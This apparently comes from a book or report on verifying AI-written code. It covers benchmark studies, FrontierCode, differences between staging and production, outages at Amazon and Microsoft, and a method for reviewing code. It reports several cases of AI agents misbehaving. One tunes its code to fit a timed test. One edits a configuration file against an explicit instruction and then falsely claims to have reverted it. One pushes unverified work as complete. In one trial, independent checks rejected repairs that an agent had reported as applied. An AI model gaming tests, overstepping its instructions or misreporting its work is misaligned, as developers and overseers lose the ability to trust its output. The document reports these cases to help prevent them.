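Another of peralice's trials shows how a model can fit code to a test without saying anything false. The task was to write a faster version of a software library for comparing networks. The automatic grader times one function on randomly generated networks of 300 points. Fable 5.2 did an unusual amount of the work outside the timed function and tuned its code to the kind of networks in the test. Someone who used the library on other kinds of networks, or had to wait for the whole program to finish, would gain less than the test result suggests.

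Edits to tests are hard to judge because many are legitimate. When the refund period grows from 14 to 30 days, an old test that expects the shop to refuse a refund on day 20 has to change. A reviewer needs to see which tests changed and why. A team can also keep a copy of the important tests where the agent can't alter them and run the final code against that copy. Researchers who compare AI models take similar precautions. The research group Epoch AI, for example, tells models not to modify the tests and then grades their code with the project's own tests, as described in its *SWE-bench Verified*. It also blocks network access and removes the project's later history, which contains the human solution.

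### What maintainers think of code that passes

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and an automatic grader runs tests on its solution. For a long time, AI companies used the results as a headline measure of how well their models program. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, examined whether passing solutions would be good enough for the projects themselves.

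METR recruited four active maintainers, who decide what enters a project's code, from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in the benchmark. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 problems and either accepted each one or requested changes. The pull requests came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). Nearly all had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included 31 that had failed, to check whether good work can fail the tests, and found that it had for only 1 of the 27 problems involved.

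The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged, without knowing which pull requests came from people, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers disagree about style, and a project's standards change over time. The rejected human solutions were mostly close to acceptable, since the maintainers rated about 85% of all human solutions as at least 80% of the way to a mergeable change.

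METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the 68% baseline, so if maintainers would accept a model's solutions to 34% of the problems, METR counted this as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below their test pass rate. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. By METR's counts, the models passed the tests on roughly 56% of the problems, which puts adjusted acceptance at about 32%. Roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have been merged.

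The maintainers recorded one of three main reasons for each rejection. One was poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Code rejected for this reason could still give correct results. The other two reasons were failures that the tests should ideally have caught: the solution didn't fix the problem, or it fixed the problem but broke something else. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases in which its passing code didn't properly solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

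METR cautions that the study isn't a fair contest between AI and people, because the models had a single attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise the code after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The reviews were also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks and might have recognized some of the old human solutions. But METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the models.

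The study covers one benchmark and models that are now more than a year old, so the 24 points can't be applied to current agents. METR also found that acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but calls this evidence weak. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a very large margin of error, when only models that were the best available at their release are compared.

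Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" and has estimated that 5% to 10% of its problems contain errors, although 93 software developers helped to screen them. OpenAI says in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that the benchmark no longer meaningfully measures models' programming ability because of design faults and contamination, meaning that models had seen some of the material during training.

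OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. The leading models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the replacement, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too loose and let incomplete fixes pass. On 9.4% of the tasks, loose tests were the main fault that experienced engineers named most often, while OpenAI's own agent-assisted review put the share at 4.1%. Other tests were too strict and rejected correct solutions, for example because the code didn't follow a detail the instructions never mentioned.

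OpenAI's explanation also applies to many company test suites. Programmers usually write the tests in a pull request to check their own solution, so these tests can reject a different solution that is equally good. They can also miss mistakes that the original programmer would not have made.

### FrontierCode

*FrontierCode* is meant to grade code as a maintainer would. More than 20 open-source developers built its tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The instructions are deliberately short, so the agent has to use the existing code to work out some of what the maintainer wants.

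Each task has a list of criteria. Some are *blockers*, which cover faults that would make a maintainer refuse the change, such as a wrong result or an edit to an unrelated part of the project. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the weighted criteria it meets, including readability. Ordinary tests check the results, other programs check which files the agent changed and how much, and an AI model judges style. The task's writer also looks for weak criteria by trying to write a wrong solution that passes and a correct one that fails.

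One of the tasks shows why a maintainer may refuse code that works correctly. The agent had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it everywhere in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and then printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same as if every line had gone through the function, so a test of the current output can't detect the problem. But if a programmer later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there, and the rest will still appear on the screen.

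Version 2.0, from October 2026, has larger tasks, more blockers and more emphasis on thoroughness. For instance, if the instructions describe a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Of the eight models Cognition tested, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. Kimi K3 scored lowest with 17.7%.

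A solution that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so the share of solutions that clear them all must be at least as high as the score and is probably higher. A score of 45.5% therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would refuse 54.5% of the solutions. The scores can't be compared with those from earlier versions because the tasks and criteria are different, so Epoch AI lists the versions separately. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that in that version Cognition gave zero to runs in which an agent had looked up the solution online.

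FrontierCode also has weaknesses. Cognition sells a coding agent, and outsiders can't check the tasks, which it keeps private so that models can't train on them. Still, preparing the benchmark showed that human maintainers had accepted flawed code. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the one the project had merged, and Cognition's checks frequently found unusual cases that the merged solution handled badly.

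### Code that works and isn't secure

While preparing the tasks, one of Cognition's agents found a security weakness in a project's own code, which people then confirmed and reported to the maintainers. Functional tests check whether code works for honest users, so they easily miss weaknesses like this, which let dishonest users do things the code should prevent.

The shop might have a page that shows a customer's refund receipt when given an order number. It finds the right receipt every time and handles numbers that don't exist. But it never checks who is asking, so anyone who types in a neighbor's order number can see the neighbor's address. If the shop runs ten tests of normal use and five attempted attacks, the page passes all ten tests but stops none of the attacks. Separate scores of 100% and 0% make it obvious that the page can't go live, while a combined score of 67% would look mediocre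 but tolerable.

Studies of AI-written code don't agree on how correctness and security are related. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviews 24 studies and reports both improvements and risks in correctness and security, with large differences between studies. The studies used different tasks and measures, and the review identifies the prompt, the specification and the developer's expertise as important influences on quality. A team therefore can't assume that an agent with a good record on functional tests also writes secure code, and has to test for attacks separately.

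### Writing tests that wrong code fails

The best protection against a misread request is to write down the expected results before anyone writes the code. Somebody who knows the rule should do this, and the examples should include the cases that people might disagree about. For the shop's refunds, a few lines are enough to begin with:

| Ordered | Delivered | Returned | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
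| March 1 | March 5 | April 2 | Money back, 28 days after delivery |
| March 1 | March 5 | April 4 | Money back, on the last day |
| March 1 | March 5 | April 5 | Store credit, one day late |
| March 1 | Customer refused the parcel | April 2 | No rule yet, so ask the managers |

The programmer or agent turns the lines with a definite answer into tests, and somebody checks that the dates and results match the table. After that, the agent may add tests but may not change these without approval. A model that counts the days from the order will now fail the test from the first line. The last line instead lets the managers decide what they want before a customer complains.

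Next, the team adds only the new tests to the code from before the change and runs them. Any test of new behavior must fail; if it passes, it doesn't test the change. FrontierCode applies this check to the tests that agents write. But if a test fails because the old code lacks a function with the right name, the failure doesn't show that the test can detect a wrong refund. Tests that protect existing features should pass on both versions.

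However, running tests on the old code can't expose a misunderstanding. The old shop gave neither money nor credit after 14 days, so a mistaken test that expects store credit for the coat would fail on the old code and pass on the new, as a good test should. The table of expected results has to catch that error.

Random inputs can reveal failures in cases that nobody thought of. The programmer states a property that should always hold, rather than one expected answer, and a program generates hundreds or thousands of inputs to look for an exception. For example, an average must lie between the smallest and largest numbers in the list, and if one number in a list of three rises by 30, the average must rise by 10. A function that returned the median instead would always pass the first check but soon fail the second. If the generator also produces empty lists, the function from the idle server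 will crash during testing, and the team can decide what it should return. For the shop, one property might be that total refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid.

The rarer a fault is, the more random inputs are needed to find it. If a fault affects one input in a thousand, 1,000 random inputs have about a 63% chance of hitting it, and 5,000 have more than a 99% chance. Tests of this size will almost certainly miss a fault that affects only one account number in a billion. Programmers should therefore add inputs that are likely to cause trouble by hand, such as zero, the last permitted day and a very long name.

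Mutation testing checks the tests. A tool adds one small fault to the code at a time and runs the tests, at least one of which should fail. In the averaging function, the tool might replace ordinary division with division that rounds down. The test with 100, 200 and 300 would still pass, because their average is a whole number. The programmer would learn that the tests also need a list whose average is not a whole number, such as 100 and 101.

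Suppose the shop's refund code has 100% coverage and the tool plants 40 faults in it. Two of them don't change what the code does, so no test could catch them, and the team leaves them out of the score. One of the two, for example, changes "30 days or fewer" to "fewer than 31 days", which means the same when the shop counts only whole days. The tests catch 28 of the remaining 38 faults, a score of about 74%, and miss the other ten even though they run every line.

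The ten missed faults are more useful than the score. If six of them are in the code that handles refused payments, the programmer knows to add tests there. The method takes time, because 40 faults can mean 40 runs of the tests, so a team might limit it to new code that handles money, access or irreplaceable data. It also measures only whether the tests detect changes to existing code. If the code and the tests both count from the wrong date, the tests can catch every planted fault and the customer with the coat will still get store credit.

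## What staging cannot show about the live system

A change can pass thorough, correct tests, work in staging and still fail in production, because staging and production differ. An AI tool may lack information about the differences because it normally works from the *repository*, the shared store of a project's code and its history. Much of the information about how the live system runs is elsewhere, such as in the settings of the live database or in the memory of a colleague who has run it for ten years.

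### What the copy leaves out

Staging commonly differs from production in eight ways, and each could hide a fault from the online shop:

| Difference | A fault that staging could miss | What an AI tool can read in the repository |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and shape of data | A page lists all of a customer's orders. It works for test customers with three orders each and fails for a wholesaler with 40,000. | The structure of the data, but not how much there is or which customers are unusual |
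| Simultaneous users | Two employees approve the same refund in the same second, and the customer gets the money twice. | The code that should prevent this, but not how often it will happen |
| Configuration and secrets | The new code needs a password for the store-credit service. Somebody added it to staging but not to production. | The names of the settings, but usually not their live values. Passwords should never be there. |
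| Permissions | The program can change the refund records in staging but can only read them in production. | The access rules, if the team keeps them as files |
| Runtime and library versions | A library needs a feature that the runtime, the software that runs the code, lacks on the live servers. | The versions that the project requires, but not always those on the live servers |
| Other teams' services | The warehouse system accepts 50 requests a second. During a sale, the new code sends 200. | The code that sends the requests, but not the other system's limit |
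| Cost | The shop pays one cent to check an address. The new code does this for each item instead of each order. | The code that requests the checks, but not the price or the number of orders |
| Unwritten rules | A release on the last evening of the month interrupts the closing of the accounts. | Nothing, until somebody writes the rule down |

Cost is easy to overlook in staging because it handles so few orders. If testers place 20 orders a day with three items each, the extra address checks cost 40 cents a day. With 50,000 real orders of the same size, they cost $1,000. In the earlier case of the $2,400 database bill, Al Hasan and Biswas note that the agent never checked the size of the data, which was 35 megabytes, about as much as ten phone photos.

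An AI tool can learn from the repository what the code needs, but it often can't learn what the live system provides. Some teams narrow this gap by keeping their server settings and access rules as files in the repository. Even then, an engineer may have changed a live setting by hand during an emergency and forgotten to update the file.

A programmer in their first week lacks many of the same facts. But they will probably remember the month-end rule after breaking it once, while a coding agent may start its next task with only the notes someone has saved for it.

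Other operational faults are visible in the repository. Khalid, Asif and colleagues (2026), in *ProdPilot*, observe that applications built with AI often fail when first deployed, for reasons such as passwords in the source code or a missing health endpoint (an address that the hosting platform calls to check that the program is running). These faults do no harm on the developer's computer, so they all appear together on the first real server.

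Khalid and colleagues trained a statistical model on 684 real deployments to predict whether a project would deploy, using automatic checks of its files. Given one new project that deployed and one that failed, the model would rate the successful one as more likely to deploy about 91% of the time. A team can therefore find many of the faults that prevent deployment without running the program. But a program that deploys and starts normally can still fail the first time it gets heavy traffic.

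### Forty connections in staging, 400 in production

A program reads and writes its database through *connections*. Opening one takes time, so each server keeps several open and reuses them. Suppose the shop's pages are slow because requests wait for a free connection, and a coding agent raises the number of connections on each server from 10 to 20. The edit changes one line and works as intended.

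| | Servers | Connections before | Connections after | Database limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staging | 2 | 20 | 40 | 250 |
| Production | 20 | 200 | 400 | 250 |

The change works in staging and may make the pages faster. In production, if all the servers restart together, the first 12 take 240 connections, the 13th gets 10 and the last seven get none. Customers whose requests reach those seven servers see errors, while everyone else can shop normally, so the fault may look random.

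Updating one server at a time delays the problem. After five updates, the servers hold exactly 250 connections, with 100 on the five new ones and 150 on the 15 old ones. The sixth server is the first that can't open all 20, so a canary release to one or two servers would look fine. If the servers open the extra connections only when they are busy, the whole release may look fine until the next sale.

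An agent with access only to the repository may be unable to work out that each server can have at most 12 connections. The limit of 250 is a setting in the live database, and the number of servers may be visible only in the hosting company's control panel. With both numbers, any current AI model could calculate that 20 servers with 20 connections each would exceed the limit.

The shop could catch this fault in staging without buying 18 more servers. Staging has a tenth as many servers as production, so the team can limit the staging database to a tenth as many connections, which is 25. The old setting needs 20 connections and still works, but the new one needs 40, so it fails in staging before it affects customers. The same method works for other shared limits, such as the number of requests a payment provider accepts each second.

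### A library that the live runtime did not support

Cloudflare Workers is a service that runs customers' code, often JavaScript, on Cloudflare's servers. Al Hasan and Biswas describe how a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live Workers application in September 2025. The developer instructed it, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code."

The agent added a library for Amazon's file storage service without checking that it would work in the Workers runtime. The live application crashed with the message "DOMParser is not defined", and the developer restored it with an emergency rollback. DOMParser is a web browser feature for reading structured documents, and Workers doesn't have it. Many JavaScript test setups simulate a browser, so code that needs DOMParser can pass its tests and still crash in Workers.

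The agent also edited the application's configuration file, against the instruction, and this stopped the system from starting. It then falsely claimed to have undone the edit. Cloudflare's deployment tool uses that file, so the repository did show where the application would run. The agent still needed to find out what Cloudflare's runtime supports, by reading the documentation or trying the library there.

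This fault was probably easy to catch. A staging copy on Workers would have had the same runtime, so one request that used the new library should have caused the same crash. But according to the developer, the agent declared the work complete and pushed the code before anyone had verified it.

### Amazon's outages and the outdated wiki

Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026, according to the *Financial Times*. In one of them, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) and *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describe what the *Financial Times* and CNBC learned from internal documents. Amazon disputed much of this reporting in a published reply.

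| Point in dispute | Press reports | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in the outages | An internal document named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. | Only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool, and its cause was unrelated to AI. |
| AI-written code | Early coverage suggested that it had caused several outages. | None of the incidents involved it. |
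| New approval rules | Senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. | Amazon introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. |
| Other precautions | A senior vice president announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. | Amazon updated its internal guidance. |

The two accounts of AI's role may conflict less than they seem to. An engineer who asks an AI tool for advice and then makes the edit by hand has made an AI-assisted change that contains no AI-written code. The internal document also covered several months, while Amazon's reply concerns a few recent outages. These differences don't explain why somebody deleted the reference, and the accounts of the approval rules do conflict. Perhaps the senior vice president described a plan that Amazon never adopted, but outsiders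 can't tell.

According to Amazon's account of the one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames its systems for letting one engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have. That may explain why so many customers noticed, but the mistake began with the outdated page.

The engineer could have found the same wiki page without an AI tool, but someone who opens the page may notice that nobody has edited it for three years, or that it mentions a server the company no longer has. A tool's summary can leave out both clues. Staging may not reveal that the page is out of date either, if the person who set it up relied on the same page.

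These outages are separate from the earlier incident with Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which affected the company's cloud division. Amazon says that division was not involved in the retail outages.

### A July fix and a November outage

Careful companies also release faults that nobody blames on AI. On November 12, 2026, most users of Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, lost access to their mailboxes, and many other Microsoft services failed. The disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, based on the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Microsoft said AI agents were not involved, and *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) treats the outage as a baseline for code that people wrote and reviewed in the traditional way.

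Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect on the network gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online. Microsoft had introduced the defect in July, in an update that fixed an earlier problem. The company released the update gradually over several weeks and saw no problems for more than three months, according to its preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026).

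The defect caused *lock contention*. A lock lets only one task at a time use something that several tasks share, such as a list in memory, while the others wait. A processor with more cores can run more tasks at once, so more of them may wait for the same lock. Microsoft's load tests missed the defect because they used older machines with fewer cores. The test traffic also differed from real traffic, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

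Microsoft's final report adds that the defect was specific to a configuration used by Exchange Online and absent from standard Windows. A load test on a standard Windows server would therefore have missed it, however powerful the machine.

North America then reached its busiest hours while Microsoft had fewer gateway servers in service than usual and traffic from its Teams messaging service had moved to the Exchange Online gateways. Microsoft says its systems would normally cope with this combination. In its preliminary report, Microsoft put the missing capacity at nearly 14% and blamed an unrelated issue from the day before. In its final report, it attributed the missing capacity to planned maintenance.

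When one of its gateway servers stopped responding, Microsoft automatically sent the traffic to the others, which then had the same problem. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding. If 100 equal servers share the traffic and 14 are out of service, each of the other 86 carries about 16% more than usual. With 80 out of service, each of the last 20 would have to carry five times its usual traffic.

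The age of the update also made recovery harder. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a Microsoft executive as saying that the company's normal rollback tools could not quickly undo a change from several months before. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the old behavior, and they began to release it about 15 hours after the outage started. They had also struggled to diagnose the problem because they had to gather data from separate internal systems. *Microsoft Declares "Code Red" After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that they exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats.

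Microsoft probably didn't need a copy of its worldwide system to find the defect. The lock contention happened inside individual servers, so one modern machine with the right configuration and enough realistic traffic might have revealed it. With the shop's database fault, each server works perfectly alone, but their combined use is too high. A team therefore has to test single servers at full load and also add up what all of them will use.

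### Checking the context of each change

A short checklist makes someone look for these facts before release. An agent can draft the answers, but a person should confirm the important ones with the live system or with whoever is responsible for it. For the shop's database connections, the completed list might look like this:

| Question | Answer | Where the team finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Will the change handle more data, or data of a different kind? | No | The code |
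| How busy does the system get? | It has 20 servers, and 22 during sales | A year of monitoring data |
| Which live settings or limits matter? | The database allows 250 connections | The live database |
| Does the change need new permissions, libraries or runtime features? | No | The code, compared with production |
| What else uses the same resource? | The accounts department's program uses 10 connections | The database's list of open connections |
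| What will it cost at full volume? | Nothing, unless the shop needs a larger database | The hosting company's price list |
| Do experienced staff know of any other rule? | The database administrator keeps 10 connections free for emergencies | The administrator |

The first calculation suggested a maximum of 12 connections per server. The checklist shows that even 11 would be too many, because 22 servers would need 242 connections, and the accounts program and the emergency reserve need another 20. The current setting of 10 is the highest that fits, so the team has to make the pages faster another way, perhaps by finding out why each request holds its connection for so long.

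Most changes need only a few of these answers, and fixing a typo on a help page needs none. Collecting the answers is slow the first time, but the team can reuse many for the next change if someone keeps them up to date.

### Making staging more like production

A small program can list the configuration settings in staging and production and report the differences. Some are deliberate, such as a test account with the payment provider, so the team keeps a list of the expected ones. If 12 settings differ and 10 are on that list, somebody investigates the other two. For passwords and other secrets, the program should check only that each one exists, still works and gives the right access, which it can do without showing anyone the values.

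The staging database should have about as many records as the live one, with the same irregularities. Teams often start from a copy of the real data and replace personal details to protect customers. Careless replacement can remove the cases that cause failures. If every customer becomes "Test User", tests in staging won't reveal that the new refund page can't handle an apostrophe or a missing surname. The replacement names should keep these features, and the copy should keep all 40,000 of the wholesaler's orders.

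A team can record real requests, send copies to the new version, and compare its answers with the old version's. This *replayed traffic* includes combinations that a tester would not think of and, if the team keeps the original timing, requests that arrive at the same moment. The copies must not reach outside services, because a replayed refund request, for example, would pay the customer twice. Replay is weak evidence about new features because no customer has used them yet.

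*Load.* A load test sends more and more requests until the system slows down or fails. It should use the same type of machine as production, reach the busiest level the team expects and continue after some servers are out of service. For the shop to survive losing three of its 20 servers, each staging server must handle about 18% more load than a production server does at its busiest. The test should also last long enough to show problems that develop slowly, such as a program that uses a little more memory every hour.

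These methods still can't reproduce everything. Replaying traffic from a quiet Tuesday won't show what happens in the December sales, and the other teams' staging systems may be just as unrealistic. For a small shop, a full-size copy of production may cost more than the failures it would prevent. Comparing settings and scaling down the limits take little effort, so it makes sense to start there.

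### Keeping the AI tool's information current

An AI tool should get facts that change, such as limits, versions and the number of servers, from the live system rather than from documents. Read-only access is enough, and it should not include secrets. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that read a local file while trying to fix an error and exposed production secrets in the logs of an outside service.

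Documents are better for information the live system can't provide, such as the reason for a limit or the rule about the end of the month. Each document should list its owner and the date somebody last checked it. The tool should be told to give the source and date of every operational fact it relies on, so that an engineer can notice an old page before following its advice.

A recent document may already be out of date. In another of Al Hasan and Biswas's cases, an agent relied on a document that was eight days old and tried to overwrite a working production environment with redundant code. Somebody may change the live system an hour after checking the page that describes it. An agent should compare a document with the live system before acting on it, and stop if they differ.

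Live information can also mislead. A count of 20 servers on a Tuesday morning is accurate, but the shop's calculation for the next sale would be wrong if it used that count. An agent can also misuse correct information. One agent in the incident study detected a process using 401% of a processor core (about four full cores), then started more background servers, which made the overload worse.

Better context could plausibly prevent failures, but researchers do not seem to have tested this directly. Khalid and colleagues come closest, with a tool that checks web projects against 50 rules for production readiness and has the developer's AI agent apply the repairs. In a trial on 23 sample projects, independent checks rejected 25 of the 237 repairs reported as applied, which is another reason not to rely on an agent's own report. But the rules concern faults visible in a project's files, and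 the trial did not measure whether information about a live system reduced failures after release.

A team can use past incidents to test whether operational facts help an AI tool spot dangerous changes. The team gives the tool the changes that caused the incidents, mixed with harmless ones, and asks which are unsafe to release. It then repeats the test in a fresh session, adding the facts that were available before each release. The tool must not see the incident reports or the later fixes. If the tool finds four of 20 dangerous changes without the facts and 12 with them, and the added facts don't cause more false alarms, they are probably worth keeping up to date.

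## How to review an AI-written change, and what reviewers miss

A reviewer who reads a change and thinks through what it would do can sometimes find a fault that tests and staging missed. This is harder with AI-written changes because they usually come with tidy code, passing tests and a confident summary, which give few hints about where to look. It helps to ask the same questions in the same order each time, especially since the worst fault may be something the agent left out.

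### A payment retry that can charge twice

Suppose customers of the online shop sometimes see an error at checkout because the payment service takes too long to respond. The managers ask for fewer failed checkouts. A coding agent submits the function and test below, and also edits a settings file.

```python
def charge_customer(order, payments):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return payments.charge(order.card, order.total)
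        except Timeout:
            log.warning("Payment timed out")
    raise PaymentFailed(order.id)

def test_retries_after_timeout():
    payments = FakePayments([Timeout, "paid"])
    assert charge_customer(order, payments) == "paid"
```

The function asks the payment service to charge the card. If the service doesn't answer in time, the function tries again, and after three attempts it reports that the payment failed. In the test, a mock payment service times out once and then accepts the payment. The edit to the settings file cuts the time limit for all outside services from ten seconds to two. The agent's summary says that checkout now handles payment timeouts and that all tests pass, which is true.

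A reviewer could check this change in seven steps:

1. Restate the intent. Before opening the code or the agent's summary, write down what the change should do and what must stay true. Here that might be "If the payment service is slow, try again, but never charge twice for one order." The managers never mentioned double charges because they took that part for granted. The order matters because people who see a recommendation first tend to lean on it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research, mostly from outside programming, in which people relied less on an AI system's advice if they had to decide before seeing it.

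2. Check that the change touches only what it must. The list of edited files takes a minute to read, and it's easier to remove an unnecessary edit than to check it. Nobody asked for the new time limit, which also affects refunds and the warehouse and would make more payments time out. In a long change, the reviewer should also decide which files are riskiest and open those first. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which reviewers were less likely to notice bugs in files further down the list.

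3. Look for what is missing. Compare the sentence from step 1 with the change before studying individual lines, which draw attention to what is already there. Nothing in this change prevents a second charge. The shop may also already have a function for safe retries that the agent didn't find.

4. Read the tests before the code. They show which cases the author thought of, and they are easier to judge before the code has made its own assumptions seem natural. This test covers only a timeout in which the service charged nothing. Kalache (2025), in *From Vibes to Outages*, a talk for engineers who keep live systems running, warned of AI-generated tests that repeat the flawed logic of the code.

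5. Read closely whatever touches data, money, permissions or deletion, because mistakes there do the most harm and are the hardest to undo. The important line here is the one that charges the card. A timeout means only that the shop received no answer in time. The payment service may have charged the card anyway, in which case the next attempt charges it again. After three such timeouts, the customer has paid three times and sees a message that the payment failed.

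6. Ask how the change fails and how the team would undo it. If one payment in 1,000 goes through after the time limit and the shop takes 50,000 orders a day, about 50 customers a day will pay at least twice. A rollback would stop new double charges but would not return any money. The team would have to find the affected customers, and the warning in the log doesn't include the order number.

7. Run it. The earlier steps have shown which case to try. The reviewer writes a mock payment service that records a charge and then times out, runs one checkout and sees two charges. This also gives the programmer a failing test to work with.

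The usual fix is an *idempotency key*, a unique code that the shop creates once for each payment and sends with every attempt. A payment service that supports these keys recognizes the repeat and returns the first result instead of charging again. The reviewer should check where the new code creates the key, because creating a new one for each attempt would not prevent duplicate charges. After three timeouts, the shop should also check with the payment service whether the payment went through before telling the customer that it failed, because many customers will otherwise press the button again.

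Step 3 depends on knowing the rest of the project. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) examined 92,042 comments that people left on specific lines of agents' pull requests in 2,034 open-source projects. About 6.5% of the comments named existing code that the change had not touched. The true share is probably higher, because the automatic method misses many such references. In one of these comments, a reviewer pointed out that the project already had a function better suited to a documentation example. The odds of such a comment rose by about 35% for each tenfold increase in the number of a project's code files. Human-written pull requests showed a similar pattern, so the difficulty seems to come more from project size than from AI.

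### How many faults reviewers find

In a 2009 study by Mäntylä and Lassenius, 77% of the issues that reviewers found in human-written code concerned how easy it was to understand and change, and 23% concerned what it did. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) also concludes that most problems fixed in review are of the first kind. Other studies, which Farrag summarizes, found more defects after release where fewer changes had been reviewed and where more of the reviewers lacked expertise in that part of the system. These are correlations, but they make it plausible that review prevents some failures and that reviewers' expertise matters.

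Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 issues in 12 small programs of 75 to 528 lines so they could measure what share reviewers found. The issues ranged from duplicated code to wrong results, but excluded very obvious ones such as crashes. The researchers collected 72 reviews from 29 developers, nearly all working professionals. In the 24 reviews done without help, developers found a median of 50% of the planted issues.

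A second reviewer is likely to miss the same difficult faults as the first. Two reviewers who each find half the faults will therefore usually find less than the 75% they would find together if their results were independent.

In another 24 reviews, the developers started from a review written by GPT-4, which reported an average of 42% of the planted issues. Their final reviews contained a median of only 50%. The developers had mostly looked at the lines that the AI review mentioned and found few other planted issues. Current AI reviewers are much better than GPT-4, but people may search even less on their own when they expect the tool to be right. Tufano and colleagues therefore suggest showing the AI review only after the human reviewer has submitted comments.

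The experiment used small human-written programs to which the researchers had added faults. Nobody seems to have run the same kind of experiment on changes written by current agents, so we don't know what share of the faults in those changes reviewers find. Maintainers in METR's study rejected about half of the AI solutions that had passed the tests, but nobody knew how many faults those solutions contained.

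Some evidence suggests that reviewers miss serious faults in agents' work. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined agents' security patches in open-source projects and found that a few weaknesses kept recurring, including path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. Reviewers often missed these weaknesses in patches they merged, but rejected other patches for minor issues. This is a good reason to do step 5 before commenting on style.

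### Whether people trust AI-written code too much

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. About 65% said they initially trusted the AI-written ones less. If they couldn't resolve a doubt about part of a change in the time available, 44% said they would typically block an AI-written pull request, compared with 19% for a human-written one. For AI-written code, they also said they relied less on test coverage and more on working through the critical cases themselves, which is sensible when the same model may have written the code and the tests.

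Developers describe less careful habits when they use AI tools for their own work. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. People who said they more often accepted code because it looked right also reported subtle bugs more often, with a correlation of 0.66, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That is strong for a survey, but both answers come from the same person's memory, and people who have had many bugs may judge their own habits more harshly.

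Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all the code, but some pieces were labeled as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labeled pieces for longer, up to 60% longer for one complex 25-line piece. Many said they had read this code more thoroughly, but the length of their eye movements, which shows how closely someone scans the lines, didn't change. The label also showed the supposed prompt, which 14 participants used in their review, so they may have spent some of the extra time comparing the prompt with the code. The researchers didn't measure whether participants found more faults.

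In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed revision, which was sometimes wrong. Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. Whether the label was "human" or "AI" had no clear effect.

An older experiment found more benefit from labels. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 laboratory study in which 28 participants could not reliably recognize AI-generated code without help. According to Rahman, Alam and colleagues, participants who knew where the code came from put more effort into checking it and did better on some measures. Together, the experiments suggest that a label may prompt people to spend more time but does not reliably improve their decisions.

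The effect of a confident summary is also uncertain. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) predicts that people will approve authoritative, automatically written descriptions without checking them. The research in *Trusting the Tool* supports this only in part. Explanations can make people rely too much on an AI system, but they reduce that overreliance when they make its answer easy to check. A summary such as "handles timeouts safely" gives the reviewer nothing to check, so a team can tell its agents to write summaries like "sends the same key with every attempt, see line 12", which the reviewer can check against the code.

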